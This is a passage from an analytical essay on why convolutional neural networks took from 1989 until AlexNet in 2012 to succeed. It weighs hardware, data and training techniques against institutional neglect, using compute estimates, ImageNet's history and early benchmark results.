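Funding was scarce but did not stop. Hinton moved to Canada in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship, and Canada's national science funding council also supported him. Sandusky (2024) reports in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a CIFAR programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception in 2004. They wanted to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build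 machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led the programme for ten years, and LeCun was an early member. Its first summer school, in 2005, brought 28 participants chosen by competition to Toronto for a week. The programme still exists as *Learning in Machines & Brains*, and its CIFAR page of that name lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

CIFAR reportedly spent about \$10 million on it over ten years. A million dollars a year, divided among researchers in several places, would not have bought a supercomputer, but AlexNet needed only two gaming GPUs. The money could buy researchers time to work and contact with one another. Hinton has credited funding for full-time research with giving him a foothold in the subject, according to the Vector Institute's *AI community celebrates Dr. Geoffrey Hinton at Evolution of Deep Learning Symposium*.

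The eight years between CIFAR's decision and AlexNet are weak evidence of how long such a programme takes to work, because at the historical rate computation also became about 26 times cheaper in that time. Anyone who credits CIFAR also has to explain why its earlier support for Hinton, from 1987, did not produce an AlexNet in the 1990s. The 2004 programme probably helped to keep a skilled group together until the other ingredients arrived, which is valuable but falls short of setting the date.

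### What theory seemed to rule out

Researchers also had technical reasons to expect large neural networks to fail, including the fear of local minima. A local minimum is a point where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse, so training stops there even if a very different set of weights would be far better. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that experiments rather than theorems eventually ended this worry. Local minima existed, but ones bad enough to trap training turned out to be fairly rare, and larger networks were easier to train.

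A crude argument suggests why size might help. Where all the derivatives are zero, the loss may curve upwards or downwards along each of $n$ independent directions, and the point is a trap only if the loss curves upwards along all of them. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance of a trap would be $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten directions and practically zero for the thousands of parameters in the zip-code network. Real directions are not independent coin tosses, so this is only an intuition. But people could already have doubted the fear of getting trapped in 1989, because the zip-code network had learned its training digits almost perfectly and so had obviously not got stuck anywhere bad. It did less well on new digits.

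Networks with many layers had a more genuine difficulty. Backpropagation multiplies the derivative by another factor at each layer, and part of that factor is the slope of the unit's activation function. A common S-shaped function, $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, never has a slope above 1/4. If the weights are about 1 in size, a path through ten such layers shrinks the derivative by a factor of at least $4^{10}$, or about a million, and the earliest layers learn almost nothing. Large weights can instead make the derivative explode. Leech and colleagues list this instability among the field's "popular errors", which is a little unfair, because the problem was real, though people were wrong to think it was permanent.

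The technique that Bengio presented in 2006 got around this problem. A program first trains each layer, without labels, to produce features from which it can reconstruct that layer's input. It then stacks the layers and adjusts the whole network using labelled examples. Bengio and colleagues write that this "pre-training" was historically important for overcoming the belief that deep networks were hard to train. It did more for the field's confidence than for AlexNet, which won in 2012 without it. Researchers had by then found, to their surprise, that the function $\max(0, x)$ made deep networks easy to train from random weights. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so it does not shrink the derivative.

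The other theoretical worry was overfitting. Leaving out some logarithms, statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form

$$E_{\text{test}} \le E_{\text{train}} + c\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $c$ is a constant and $d$ measures the model's flexibility, which for a neural network tends to grow with the number of parameters. Once $d$ is as large as $n$, the guarantee is worthless, because it allows an error of 100% or more. Leech and colleagues argue that researchers misapplied the theory, took overfitting to be unavoidable in large networks and confined themselves to small ones.

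But a network can work well without a theoretical guarantee. The zip-code network had more parameters than training digits, and it still read 95% of new digits correctly. LeNet-5 had one parameter per training image, and AlexNet had fifty. Overfitting was still a real risk, so the theory was a good reason to look for remedies, though not to give up. The AlexNet team found substantial overfitting without dropout, and they calculated that each label provided only about ten bits of information for setting the network's 60 million parameters.

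The mistaken beliefs are the best evidence that some of the delay was unnecessary, because anyone could have checked them against the parameter counts and error rates of the Bell Labs networks. But refuting them convincingly required a very large network working on a hard problem, and researchers had to wait for enough computing power and data to train one.

### Whether the sceptics were wrong

Many sceptics judged neural networks correctly on the results they had. If a method needs six ingredients, each either present or missing, there are 64 possible combinations, and only the complete one works (the Anna Karenina principle). A reviewer who sees any of the other 63 sees the method fail. Convolutional networks were unimpressive on the small photograph collections of the 2000s, and reviewers had no duty to imagine how they would do with a million images. By the AlexNet team's own account,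 vision researchers switched to them within a year or two of seeing the evidence.

This is a good defence of people who asked for better results. It does not cover the reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper because it used a neural network, since no result could have satisfied them. It also does not cover people who concluded from "this does not work yet" that "this cannot work". And if reviewers reject work on the separate parts, fewer people remain who might combine them.

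The Anna Karenina principle creates a deeper problem for the institutional explanation. If ingredient $i$ becomes available in year $t_i$, the method can win no earlier than

$$T = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k)$$

Supplying an ingredient sooner changes the date only if that ingredient was the last to arrive. Kinder reviewers in 1995 would therefore have moved the date only if they had led somebody to supply the last ingredient sooner. An epilogue to the AlexNet paper calls the labelled photographs of ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". The people who collected those photographs did not need neural networks to be respectable, and entries using hand-designed features won the first two ImageNet contests. The games industry did not need neural networks to be respectable to build GPUs, either.

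Supporters of the institutional explanation can still point to training techniques. Using $\max(0, x)$ requires no extra resources, and Bengio and colleagues note that neuroscientists had long proposed something similar and that some convolutional networks already used it. A larger community would probably have noticed the advantages of both this function and dropout earlier. This seems plausible, but better training techniques alone could have moved the date only if the photographs and GPUs were already available.

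The taboo against neural networks in machine learning had also weakened at least a year before AlexNet's ImageNet result, though it persisted in computer vision. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post about another leading machine learning conference, reported four sessions on neural networks and noted that researchers were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural".

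Another objection is to the word "lottery". Any successful method has to run on some machine, so it will always look well matched to its hardware, even if luck played no part. GPUs handle large, dense blocks of arithmetic well but are slow to move data in and out of memory, and engineers have found learning methods that suit those limits. Brains have to run on about 20 watts, so they use sparse connections and reuse the same circuits over time. If GPUs and brains carry out similar kinds of learning, the underlying principles may be close to inevitable, with hardware determining only their form. Physical limits also push chip designers towards certain designs. On this view, neural networks would eventually have prevailed whatever hardware people had built for video games.

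That may well be right about which method wins, but it explains little about when. Even if parallel chips were bound to come, they could have become cheap ten years earlier or later than the 2000s. The history gives some support to both sides. Advocates of neural networks had described the hardware they needed about two decades before GPUs supplied it, so they did not simply fit their ideas to the available chips, but they could not say who would build that hardware.

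There is also a problem with the witnesses. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio ended up on the winning side, and much of the testimony about rejection and ridicule comes from them and their colleagues. People whose unfashionable methods never worked are seldom asked for their memories, though many of them could tell similar stories. A forecaster can put this in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{rejected})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{rejected})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{bad})}$$

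Reviewers presumably reject bad methods at least as often as good ones, so the last fraction is at most about 1. A history of rejection therefore doesn't raise the odds that a method is good. At most, it shows that reviewers' decisions are less informative than they seem.

Hinton's advice has the same limitation. Liz Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, quotes him telling researchers to look for something where "people are doing it wrong", and to keep going until they understand why they are mistaken. He told Communications of the ACM that people with good intuitions should follow them, and that it does not matter what people with bad intuitions do. This may be sound advice for a scientist choosing a career, but it does not help a funder, who has to decide which scientist has good intuitions.

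### Looking for methods with few people

The institutional explanation suggests that forecasters should look for methods whose ingredients all exist but whose research community is small. Suppose a method lacks one simple trick, and each researcher has a small chance $p$ per year of finding it. With $N$ researchers, the expected wait is about $1/(Np)$ years. Adding 20 people to a community of 20 halves the wait, while adding 20 to a community of 20,000 shortens it by only about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the trick exists, which nobody knows about a neglected method. Since bad methods also have small communities, a small community justifies testing a method but not expecting it to succeed.

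Before spending money on a neglected method, a forecaster should find out what it needs to run properly. If it lacks only good code, a small team can write that, as Simard and his co-authors did. A method that needs a new chip is a much larger bet. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs \$30 million to \$80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and notes that it pays off only if people will use it for more than three years. Until someone is willing to spend that much, the method is closer to premature than to overlooked. She also thinks the problem is getting worse, because chipmakers now design their products around the operations that today's neural networks use. Capsule networks, an alternative design for vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on these chips. Slow or disappointing results on a GPU may therefore be due more to the chip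 than to the method.

Asking critics exactly why they reject the method also helps. If they say it did worse than the standard method on a given benchmark at a given size, that is evidence, and the forecaster can check whether the missing ingredients have become cheaper since then. Critics may instead make a theoretical claim, such as "networks that large must overfit", which a reader in 1998 could have tested against LeNet-5's published results in an afternoon.

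## Dating each missing ingredient

Both explanations have a claim on the 23 years between the zip-code network and AlexNet, and dates offer a way to divide those years between them. List the ingredients, and for each one find the year $a_i$ when a university group could first have afforded it, whether or not any group did. Until the last of those years the method was premature, and from then until 2012 it was overlooked:

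$$2012 - 1989 = \underbrace{\left(\max_i a_i - 1989\right)}_{\text{premature}} + \underbrace{\left(2012 - \max_i a_i\right)}_{\text{overlooked}}$$

The institutional delay consists of the years when the method was overlooked. The dates are meaningful only if we set a limit on the resources available to researchers. A reasonable limit is a few thousand dollars of equipment, a year or two of work by a small team, and training runs of no more than two months.

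### Hinton's four reasons

Hinton's four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people serve as a list of missing ingredients. According to Skynet Today's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning*, he said that labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers chose the starting weights badly and used the wrong activation function in each unit.

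That version is second-hand, and Hinton's own accounts are vaguer about the techniques. In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he mentions only "a few technical tricks", alongside a lot of data and computing power. In his Turing Award lecture, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, he adds dropout to the tricks and calls the increase in computing power "the deciding factor".

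The figure for computers holds up well. Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much arithmetic as training the 1989 zip-code network, in about twice the time, so its hardware ran about four million times as fast. The figure for data depends on whether one counts images or pixel values. AlexNet had only about 165 times as many training images as the 1989 network, but nearly 100,000 times as many pixel values.

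Starting weights matter because errors of scale multiply from layer to layer. If each unit in a layer has $n$ inputs, and the starting weights are random with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the signal changes by a factor of about $n\sigma^2$ per layer (ignoring the curve). After $L$ layers the factor is

$$(n\sigma^2)^L$$

With 100 inputs and $\sigma = 0.05$, the signal's variance falls to about a millionth of its original value after ten layers. Setting $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the variance steady. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published an analysis of this problem in 2010 that helped a great deal with deep networks.

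The scaling of starting weights can hardly explain the delay. In 1989 the Bell Labs group was already giving smaller starting weights to units with more inputs, and AlexNet won with the same spread of starting weights in every layer.

The curve is a better candidate. Between 2009 and 2011, groups around LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all found that $\max(0, x)$ worked better than the traditional S-shaped curves. It takes almost no computation, so if we date it by when computers could handle it, its date is 1989. An experiment bears on the separate question of whether anyone could have noticed its advantage then.

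### Replaying 1989 with hindsight

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the zip-code network to see how much 33 years of hindsight could improve it. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same number of training and test examples. His version misclassified 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern techniques one at a time.

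| Version of the network | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's baseline | 82 |
| With a modern loss function | 87 |
| Plus a newer rule for updating the weights | 72 |
| Plus training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Plus dropout and $\max(0, x)$ | 32 |
| Baseline with about seven times more training data | 54 |
| Modern techniques and seven times more data | 24 |

Techniques alone removed about 60% of the errors. The largest gain came from shifting the images, and the Bell Labs group was already training on distorted copies of its digits by 1998. Switching the activation function to $\max(0, x)$ gave no substantial improvement on its own. A researcher who tried it in 1989 on a network of that size would probably have gone back to the old activation function, so its nominal date of 1989 is somewhat too early.

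Both kinds of improvement required more computation. The full set of techniques needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, and Karpathy estimates that this would have lengthened the three-day training run to almost twelve days. The run that added only data made 100 passes through 50,000 digits, which would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation.

The benefit of the extra data also depends on when one adds it. It removes 28 errors when added to the baseline but only 8 when added after the techniques, because the data and the techniques both work partly by reducing the same overfitting. Chance could shift these counts by about five, and Karpathy was checking results on the test digits while he chose his changes, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

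He also tried a miniature vision transformer with roughly the same number of parameters and amount of arithmetic, but could not get it to match the convolutional network. Other well-known inventions, such as connections that skip layers, only matter in much larger networks. After the changes in the table, he was running out of easy improvements. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

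Karpathy's laptop repeated the three-day run in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster. A far more powerful GPU was slower than the laptop because the network was too small to keep it busy. Networks therefore had to grow beyond their 1989 size before cheap parallel computing could help much.

### How little an expert had to be told

Another way to size up the missing techniques is to count the bits needed to describe them. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert who knows everything known up to the creation of the ImageNet test set and then falls asleep. They ask for the shortest message that would let this expert, on waking, reproduce a later result. (Their purpose was to find out whether researchers had collectively overfitted the test set. A short message leaves little room for information about the test images to leak into the design.)

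Their main example is ResNet-152, a convolutional network with a top-5 error of 4.49%. The message is between 426 and 1,032 bits long, depending on how they count English words and whether the expert already knows AlexNet. The upper figure is 129 bytes, which is shorter than a full SMS text message. Batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, accounts for about 100 of those bits.

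Leech and colleagues cite the 1,032 bits as what one would have to add to the best practices of 2011. But Arora and Zhang's expert falls asleep in 2012, with a vocabulary that already includes dropout and $\max(0, x)$. The figure therefore covers the step from about AlexNet's time to ResNet and leaves out the step from 1989 to AlexNet. That earlier step also seems small by the same measure. At one bit per character, a sentence telling a reader in 1989 to switch off half the units at random during training would take about 100 bits.

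A short message can still be very hard to find. There are $2^{100}$ messages of 100 bits, and a researcher has to pick out the good one by insight and experiment. If an idea helps only in large networks, each experiment needs a large network, so the search depends on the price of computing. The bit counts are good evidence that knowledge could spread quickly once somebody had it, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have had it sooner.

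### AlexNet on older machines

The date for computing needs a calculation. Training time follows from

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

where utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real program achieves. The zip-code network's multiply-and-add steps came to about $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP of training.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* makes the same count for AlexNet. It multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image and 6 FLOP per step to get about $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. An estimate from the GPUs' running time gives a similar figure, $5.0 \times 10^{17}$. OpenAI assumes 33% utilisation for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, and aims for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

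Epoch AI lists the GTX 580, the card that the AlexNet team used, at $1.58 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second. For the older machines, peak speed is the number of arithmetic units, times the clock rate, times the operations per tick:

- The MIPS R10000, the workstation-class processor on which LeCun's group trained LeNet-5, ran at 200 MHz and could do two operations per tick.
- ASCI Red, a machine for simulating nuclear weapons and the fastest supercomputer of 1997, had about 7,300 processors at 200 MHz, each doing one operation per tick.
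- Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, a gaming card from late 2006, had 128 units at 1.35 GHz, each doing two operations per tick.

| Machine | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Assumed utilisation | Estimated time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One R10000 processor, late 1990s | $4 \times 10^8$ | 17% | 220 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ | 17% | 3 weeks |
| One GeForce 8800 GTX, 2006 | $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ | 33% | 7 weeks |
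| Two GTX 580s, as used | $3.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 33% | 5 days |

The table's figures are estimates, and the older machines would probably have been slower. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on the R10000, which means it ran at about 3% of the chip's peak speed. At that rate, AlexNet would have taken well over a thousand years. The three-week estimate for ASCI Red assumes that thousands of processors could work on one network without waiting for one another, which nobody knew how to do in 1997. The last row is a fair check on the method because the real run took five to six days.

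Memory was another limit. AlexNet's 60 million parameters take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Training also stores a derivative and a running average for every parameter, which brings the total to 720 megabytes. The 8800 GTX had 768 megabytes, which left almost no room for the unit outputs that backpropagation also needs. The GTX 580 had 3 gigabytes, and the Toronto team still had to split the network across two cards. A group in 2007 would have needed perhaps four cards and some tedious programming, but a few thousand dollars would have covered the cards.

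Research also takes more computing than a single successful run, because the first design is rarely right. Twenty trials at seven weeks each would take almost three years. On two GTX 580s, which went on sale in late 2010, they would take about three and a half months. So the date when computing became sufficient lies between 2007, when a group that already knew what to build could have done one run, and 2010, when a group could have found the design by trial and error.

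Jeff Dean, who later led Google's AI research, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training a neural network with up to 64 processors, convinced that this would be enough to make networks interesting. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) says the field needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and that computers reached that level in about 2008. That date fits, because a million times the working speed of the Bell Labs workstation is $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, between what the 2006 card and the GTX 580 could deliver in practice.

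Better techniques can partly make up for a lack of computing power. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 researchers could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the computation. With those techniques, the R10000 would have needed about five years instead of 220, and the 8800 GTX about a day. Five years is still too long for one workstation, but a well-funded 1990s laboratory with thirty of them might have trained the network in a couple of months. Researchers found many of these techniques by running large numbers of experiments on fast GPUs, so the techniques were not really available in 1998.

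### What researchers did with the computing they had

Researchers in 2010 used far less computing power than they could have bought. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. That compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Their trend line for 2010 is at about $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, which a single GTX 580 could perform in about six minutes. AlexNet used more than 2,000 times as much. The early trend is based on only 19 systems, but only an enormous error in it could explain a gap that large.

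For most of the period, however, fashion seems to have had little influence on computing use. OpenAI extended its analysis back to 1959 and found that the booms and slumps in AI funding barely show up in the amount of compute that learning systems used, which roughly followed the improvement in chips. This fits the compute explanation. The institutional explanation fits better in the last few years before 2012, when the hardware on sale could do much more than most people used it for.

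A few groups did notice that graphics cards could speed up neural networks. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on one in 2004 and made it nearly twenty times faster, as Dean reports. In 2006 three Microsoft researchers, Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard, made convolutional networks three to four times faster in the same way. Programmers then had to write the arithmetic as instructions for drawing pictures. Nvidia removed that obstacle in late 2006 when it announced CUDA, a platform for running other kinds of program on its cards.

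Speedups then became much larger. Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford reported speedups of up to 72.6 times over the best program for an ordinary processor, though only for networks that learned without labels. In 2009 Hinton's students used CUDA to train a speech recogniser that slightly beat the best existing systems. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues used GPUs to train large, plain, fully connected networks on distorted copies of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate to 0.35%. The ideas they used had been around for decades, according to Skynet Today. By 2011 convolutional networks trained on GPUs were winning vision contests.

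At the historical rate of improvement, 1.5-fold a year, a fourfold speedup saves about three years of waiting and a 70-fold speedup saves more than ten. If graphics cards had not existed, ordinary processors improving at that rate from the R10000 onward could have completed an AlexNet run in two months by roughly 2016. The video game market therefore seems to have brought convolutional networks forward by several years. Unsuitable hardware could still have held them back, since a chip designed for neural networks in the 1990s might have brought them forward even further.

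Most people ignored CUDA at first. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, but the company refused when he asked for a free one in return. This is perhaps the clearest case of an overlooked ingredient in this history, because any of those researchers could have bought the hardware in a shop.

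### The making of ImageNet

Labelled photographs were the other ingredient that was hard to obtain. Before leading the ImageNet project, Fei-Fei Li built a collection called Caltech 101, with about 9,000 images in 101 categories. She found candidates with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months. Her own programs did better with more data, and other groups adopted the collection as a benchmark. When she arrived at Princeton in January 2007, she decided to build a collection covering nearly every kind of object people commonly see.

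Li first planned to hire dozens of undergraduates to check the images, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which had opened a couple of years earlier, cut the time to two years and let three people look at each picture. The finished collection held 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

Colleagues doubted that existing programs could use so much data, and a mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far". The project strained her research budget. When she presented ImageNet at the main vision conference in 2009, it had 3.2 million images, but the organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li started the annual contest partly to attract attention. It drew 11 teams in 2010 and fewer in 2011, and results improved so little in the second year that she wondered whether the project had failed.

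Her plans did not involve neural networks. She has described her first reaction to AlexNet's result as disbelief, because most people in the field considered neural networks outdated. Advocates of neural networks were not waiting for her photographs either. In the abstract for a talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, Hinton argued that vision systems would have to learn most of their features from unlabelled pictures, and gave a collection of 80 million small colour images as an example.

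Even without Mechanical Turk, a determined group with a good budget could probably have had enough labelled images for AlexNet by 2005 or 2006, provided that image search could already find enough pictures for each category. AlexNet needed only the images used in the contest, about 1.4 million, or a tenth of the full collection. If the work scales in proportion, Li's undergraduates could have labelled that many in under two years. Her experience with Caltech 101 gives a similar estimate. At 9,000 images in three months, one person would need about 40 years for 1.4 million, and two dozen people would need less than two years.

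A decade earlier the same project would have been far harder. According to Understanding AI, collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. The 1.2 million training images, at 256 by 256 pixels in colour, also take up about 236 gigabytes uncompressed, which would have filled dozens of ordinary hard disks in 1998.

### Dividing the 23 years

Putting the dates together gives the following rough timetable.

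| Ingredient | Affordable | In use |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, x)$ | 1989, though its value shows only in larger networks | 2009–2011 |
| Well-scaled starting weights | 1989 | 1989 at Bell Labs; widely after 2010 |
| Dropout | 1989, at some cost in training time | 2012 |
| A million labelled photographs | about 2005 or 2006 | 2009, and as a contest in 2010 |
| Enough computing for one run | about 2007 | 2012 |
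| Enough computing for twenty trials | about 2010 | 2012 |

Computing was the last ingredient to become affordable. On that basis, the method was premature for 18 to 21 of the 23 years, and institutions could be responsible for the remaining two to five. Two years seems more realistic if AlexNet's design took many attempts to find, and five if it was obvious once the hardware existed.

Whether ImageNet could have been built sooner changes the answer only moderately. If it could not, the photographs date from 2009 or 2010, and institutions account for at most two or three years of the delay. The Toronto team needed most of that time to learn about the contest, write the software and run the experiments. If someone could have chosen to collect the photographs earlier, the ImageNet dates no longer limit the estimate, which returns to the full range of two to five years. The photographs might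 have arrived three or four years sooner, but training on them would have had to wait for the graphics cards.

Institutions can be blamed for much more than five years of the delay only if we raise the limit on what researchers could afford. If a government had lent neural network researchers its best supercomputer in 1997, and they had solved the problem of dividing up the work, then 15 of the 23 years would count as institutional delay. Delay can always be reclassified this way by assuming a large enough budget. Epoch AI calculates that the graphics cards of 2012 could have supported a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, about 200 million times AlexNet's, if someone had bought 16 million of them for about \$5 billion. No sensible funder would have paid for either project on the evidence available, so the limit of a few thousand dollars seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether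 a method was ready.

A deeper problem with dividing the delay among the ingredients is that they needed one another. Suppose computing became affordable in 2008 and photographs in 2009. If photographs had been affordable from the start, the method could have won one year sooner, but affordable computing alone would not have helped, because the photographs would still have been missing until 2009. Adding up the years that each ingredient's absence contributed would therefore explain only one year of the twenty-year delay, even though supplying both in 1989 would have removed all of it.

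That example still treats the dates as independent, but they weren't. If Brown and Fogelson are right that ideas and data follow from computing, cheaper chips ten years earlier would have made the photographs and techniques available sooner too, though nobody can say by how much. A larger community in the early 2000s would also have created demand for suitable chips and labelled pictures, changing some of the dates in the timetable.

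For a neglected method today, it is therefore more useful to estimate when each missing ingredient will be available than to work out how much each one contributed to the delay. The hard part is estimating how large a network has to be before its advantage shows. Dean's guess in 1990 was too low by a factor of more than ten thousand, and the price trend doesn't help with this estimate.

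## Signs of promise visible before 2012

In 2005 or 2010, before AlexNet, anyone who followed the field could see convolutional networks' sales to banks, published error rates and contest results, and the handful of researchers who refused to change topic. In hindsight these signs all seem to point to success. But a forecaster also needs to know how often methods that later failed showed the same signs, because a sign that most methods show is weak evidence about any one of them.

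### Paid use on a narrow task

Companies were using convolutional networks in products long before 2012. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, date the first commercial use to 1993, when cash machines in Europe and the United States began using one to read cheques. By the late 1990s, they write, the Bell Labs system was reading more than 10% of all American cheques. Microsoft then used convolutional networks in several products that read print and handwriting, including Arabic and Chinese. By 2010 Google was using one to find faces and licence plates in Street View, NEC was using one to estimate the age and gender of supermarket customers in Japan, and several American airports had a surveillance system based on one.

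This is decent evidence that the method worked for people other than its inventors. But the buyers did not all judge the method independently, since AT&T's success with cheques prompted Microsoft to try it.

Paid use was also common among methods that never came to lead computer vision. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, remarks that a history of AI written in the early 2000s would have stressed support vector machines, decision trees, swarm intelligence and evolutionary computation, because they drove many successful applications at the time. An investor who backed every method with customers in 2000 would have backed all of these. A sale shows that a method does one job well enough at one price, but it doesn't show whether the method will do a harder job.

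### One design on several tasks

Convolutional networks also worked on tasks other than reading text. Researchers had used them to detect faces by 1994, and face detectors from 2004 and 2007 combined record accuracy with real-time speed, according to the 2010 survey by LeCun and colleagues. The survey also lists obstacle avoidance for off-road robots, image restoration and segmentation (dividing an image into meaningful regions). A group at MIT used convolutional networks to trace neurons through stacks of brain slices a few nanometres thick, with results the survey calls "stunning". The survey gives no error rates for faces or segmentation, so a reader in 2010 would have had to look up each paper to see how large the advantage was.

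The best-documented case is NORB, a collection of toy photographs described in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (LeCun, Huang and Bottou, 2004). The researchers used 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted every toy the same green, so that colour and texture could not help identify it, and photographed each one on a turntable with a pair of cameras. Each toy appeared from 9 heights and 36 directions under 6 kinds of lighting, which made 97,200 pairs of images. The programs trained on five toys from each category and then had to classify the other five.

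The simplest test used 24,300 training pairs, with each toy centred on a plain background.

| Method | Input | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | both cameras, full size | 30.2% |
| Nearest neighbour (copy the label of the most similar training image) | both cameras, full size | 18.4% |
| Support vector machine | both cameras, compressed to 95 numbers | 13.3% |
| Support vector machine | one camera, 32 by 32 pixels | 12.6% |
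| Convolutional network | both cameras, full size | 6.6% |

The support vector machine used reduced images because training on the full ones had not finished after several days. The convolutional network took in 18 times as many numbers as the support vector machine that used 32-by-32 images, but needed about a quarter as much arithmetic to classify an image.

This was a clear result on three-dimensional objects, and it appeared at CVPR, one of the conferences that vision researchers followed most closely. These researchers still had reasonable grounds for discounting it. The people who built the dataset were also the leading advocates of the winning method. None of the rival methods used SIFT or anything like it, so the comparison left out the approach that most of the field relied on. The images showed green toys on a turntable, which look very different from ordinary photographs, and removing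 colour and texture took away clues that a practical system would use.

A forecaster using this sign would certainly have picked support vector machines too, since people had applied them to digits, faces and many problems outside vision. People could keep the same classifier for each new task, but they usually had to choose new features, whereas a convolutional network learned its features from the new images. Convolutional networks still needed some redesign. For NORB, the researchers chose by hand which filters received images from the left camera, the right camera or both. The forecaster would therefore also need to know how many weeks of expert work each new task took, which published papers rarely report.

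### Error that falls as data grow

Most learning methods improve with more examples, so the useful signs of promise are that a method's error keeps falling after other methods have levelled off, and that training stays practical as the dataset grows.

NORB provided early evidence on affordability. LeCun, Huang and Bottou made ten randomly altered copies of every training pair, shifting, rotating and rescaling the toys, and so enlarged the training set to 243,000. The convolutional network scored 7.1% on a test set altered in the same way, hardly worse than before on a harder task. They could not train support vector machines on the larger set at all. A support vector machine of this kind compares training examples with one another, and the size of the problem grows with the square of their number. To separate just two of the five categories, it had to deal with 9,720 examples in the small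 set and 97,200 in the large one:

$$9{,}720^2 \approx 94 \text{ million} \qquad\qquad 97{,}200^2 \approx 9.4 \text{ billion}$$

For methods that compared every pair of training examples, ten times the data meant a hundred times as many comparisons. A convolutional network processes one example at a time, so the computation for a pass through the data grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

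The network also did fairly well when the toys stood in front of photographs (10.6% error), and less well when other objects cluttered the scene (16.7%). With only one camera, the error on cluttered scenes rose to 39.9%. Most photographs come from one camera, so a sceptic could reasonably have cited this result.

The experiment took little compute. Training ran for about 250,000 steps, each with 3.9 million multiply-and-add operations in the forward pass. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 6 trillion FLOP in total, roughly 1/80,000 of what AlexNet needed. Even the workstation processor that trained LeNet-5 could have done it in under a week. Anyone who doubted the result in 2004 could have repeated the experiment and added SIFT to the comparison.

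Five years later, the 2009 paper *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, by Kevin Jarrett, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and LeCun, gave a proper curve of error against data. The lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce its main results. The group trained small convolutional networks on between 20 and 4,860 NORB images per category. They also tested a network with random, untrained filters, in which only the final classifier learned. With few images, the random filters did about as well as the learned ones. As the number of images grew, error stayed high with the random filters but kept falling with the learned ones, to 5.6% on the full set.

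Learning the filters helped only when there was enough training data. This is probably the most informative result published before 2012 about how convolutional networks would perform with a million photographs. However, the 4,860 images in each category showed only five toys, so the curve measures the effect of more views of each toy much better than the effect of more toys.

In 2010, however, a much simpler system correctly classified 97% of the images in the same dataset, NORB, better than any previously published result. It used a single layer of features found by clustering small image patches. A reader who looked only at the best score would have concluded that deep networks were unnecessary.

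### What Caltech-101 seemed to show

In the 2000s many vision researchers judged methods on Caltech-101, a small image collection that Fei-Fei Li built before ImageNet. The standard test allowed 30 training images per category, and convolutional networks did very badly on it. *Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2008), a talk from May of that year, reported a recognition rate of 20% for an ordinary convolutional network. HMAX, an MIT system whose first layer used fixed filters modelled on the brain, reached 56%. *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2009) included a slide on the same problem.

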